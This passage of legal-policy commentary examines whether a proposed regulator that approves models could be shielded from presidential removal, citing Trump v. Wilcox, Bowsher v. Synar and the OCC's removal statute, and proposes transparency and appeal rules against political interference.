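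Defenders of independence can cite one exception. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the court distinguished the Federal Reserve as a partly private body in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Jayapal's framework also uses those banks as a model, but for the chartered companies. The Authority would not be a bank, so the exception is unlikely to cover it. Congress could not give itself the power to remove the Authority's leaders either, because *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars it from holding that power over officials who carry out the law.

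The OCC has never had much independence of this kind. The statute lets a president remove the comptroller for any reason, as long as the president sends that reason to the Senate. A bill could still make political interference harder to hide by requiring the Authority to publish its reasons for each decision, log its contacts with the White House and defend refusals in court. An applicant with a good case could then overturn a vindictive refusal. These rules would do much less to restrain a regulator who approves every model, because no company would appeal.
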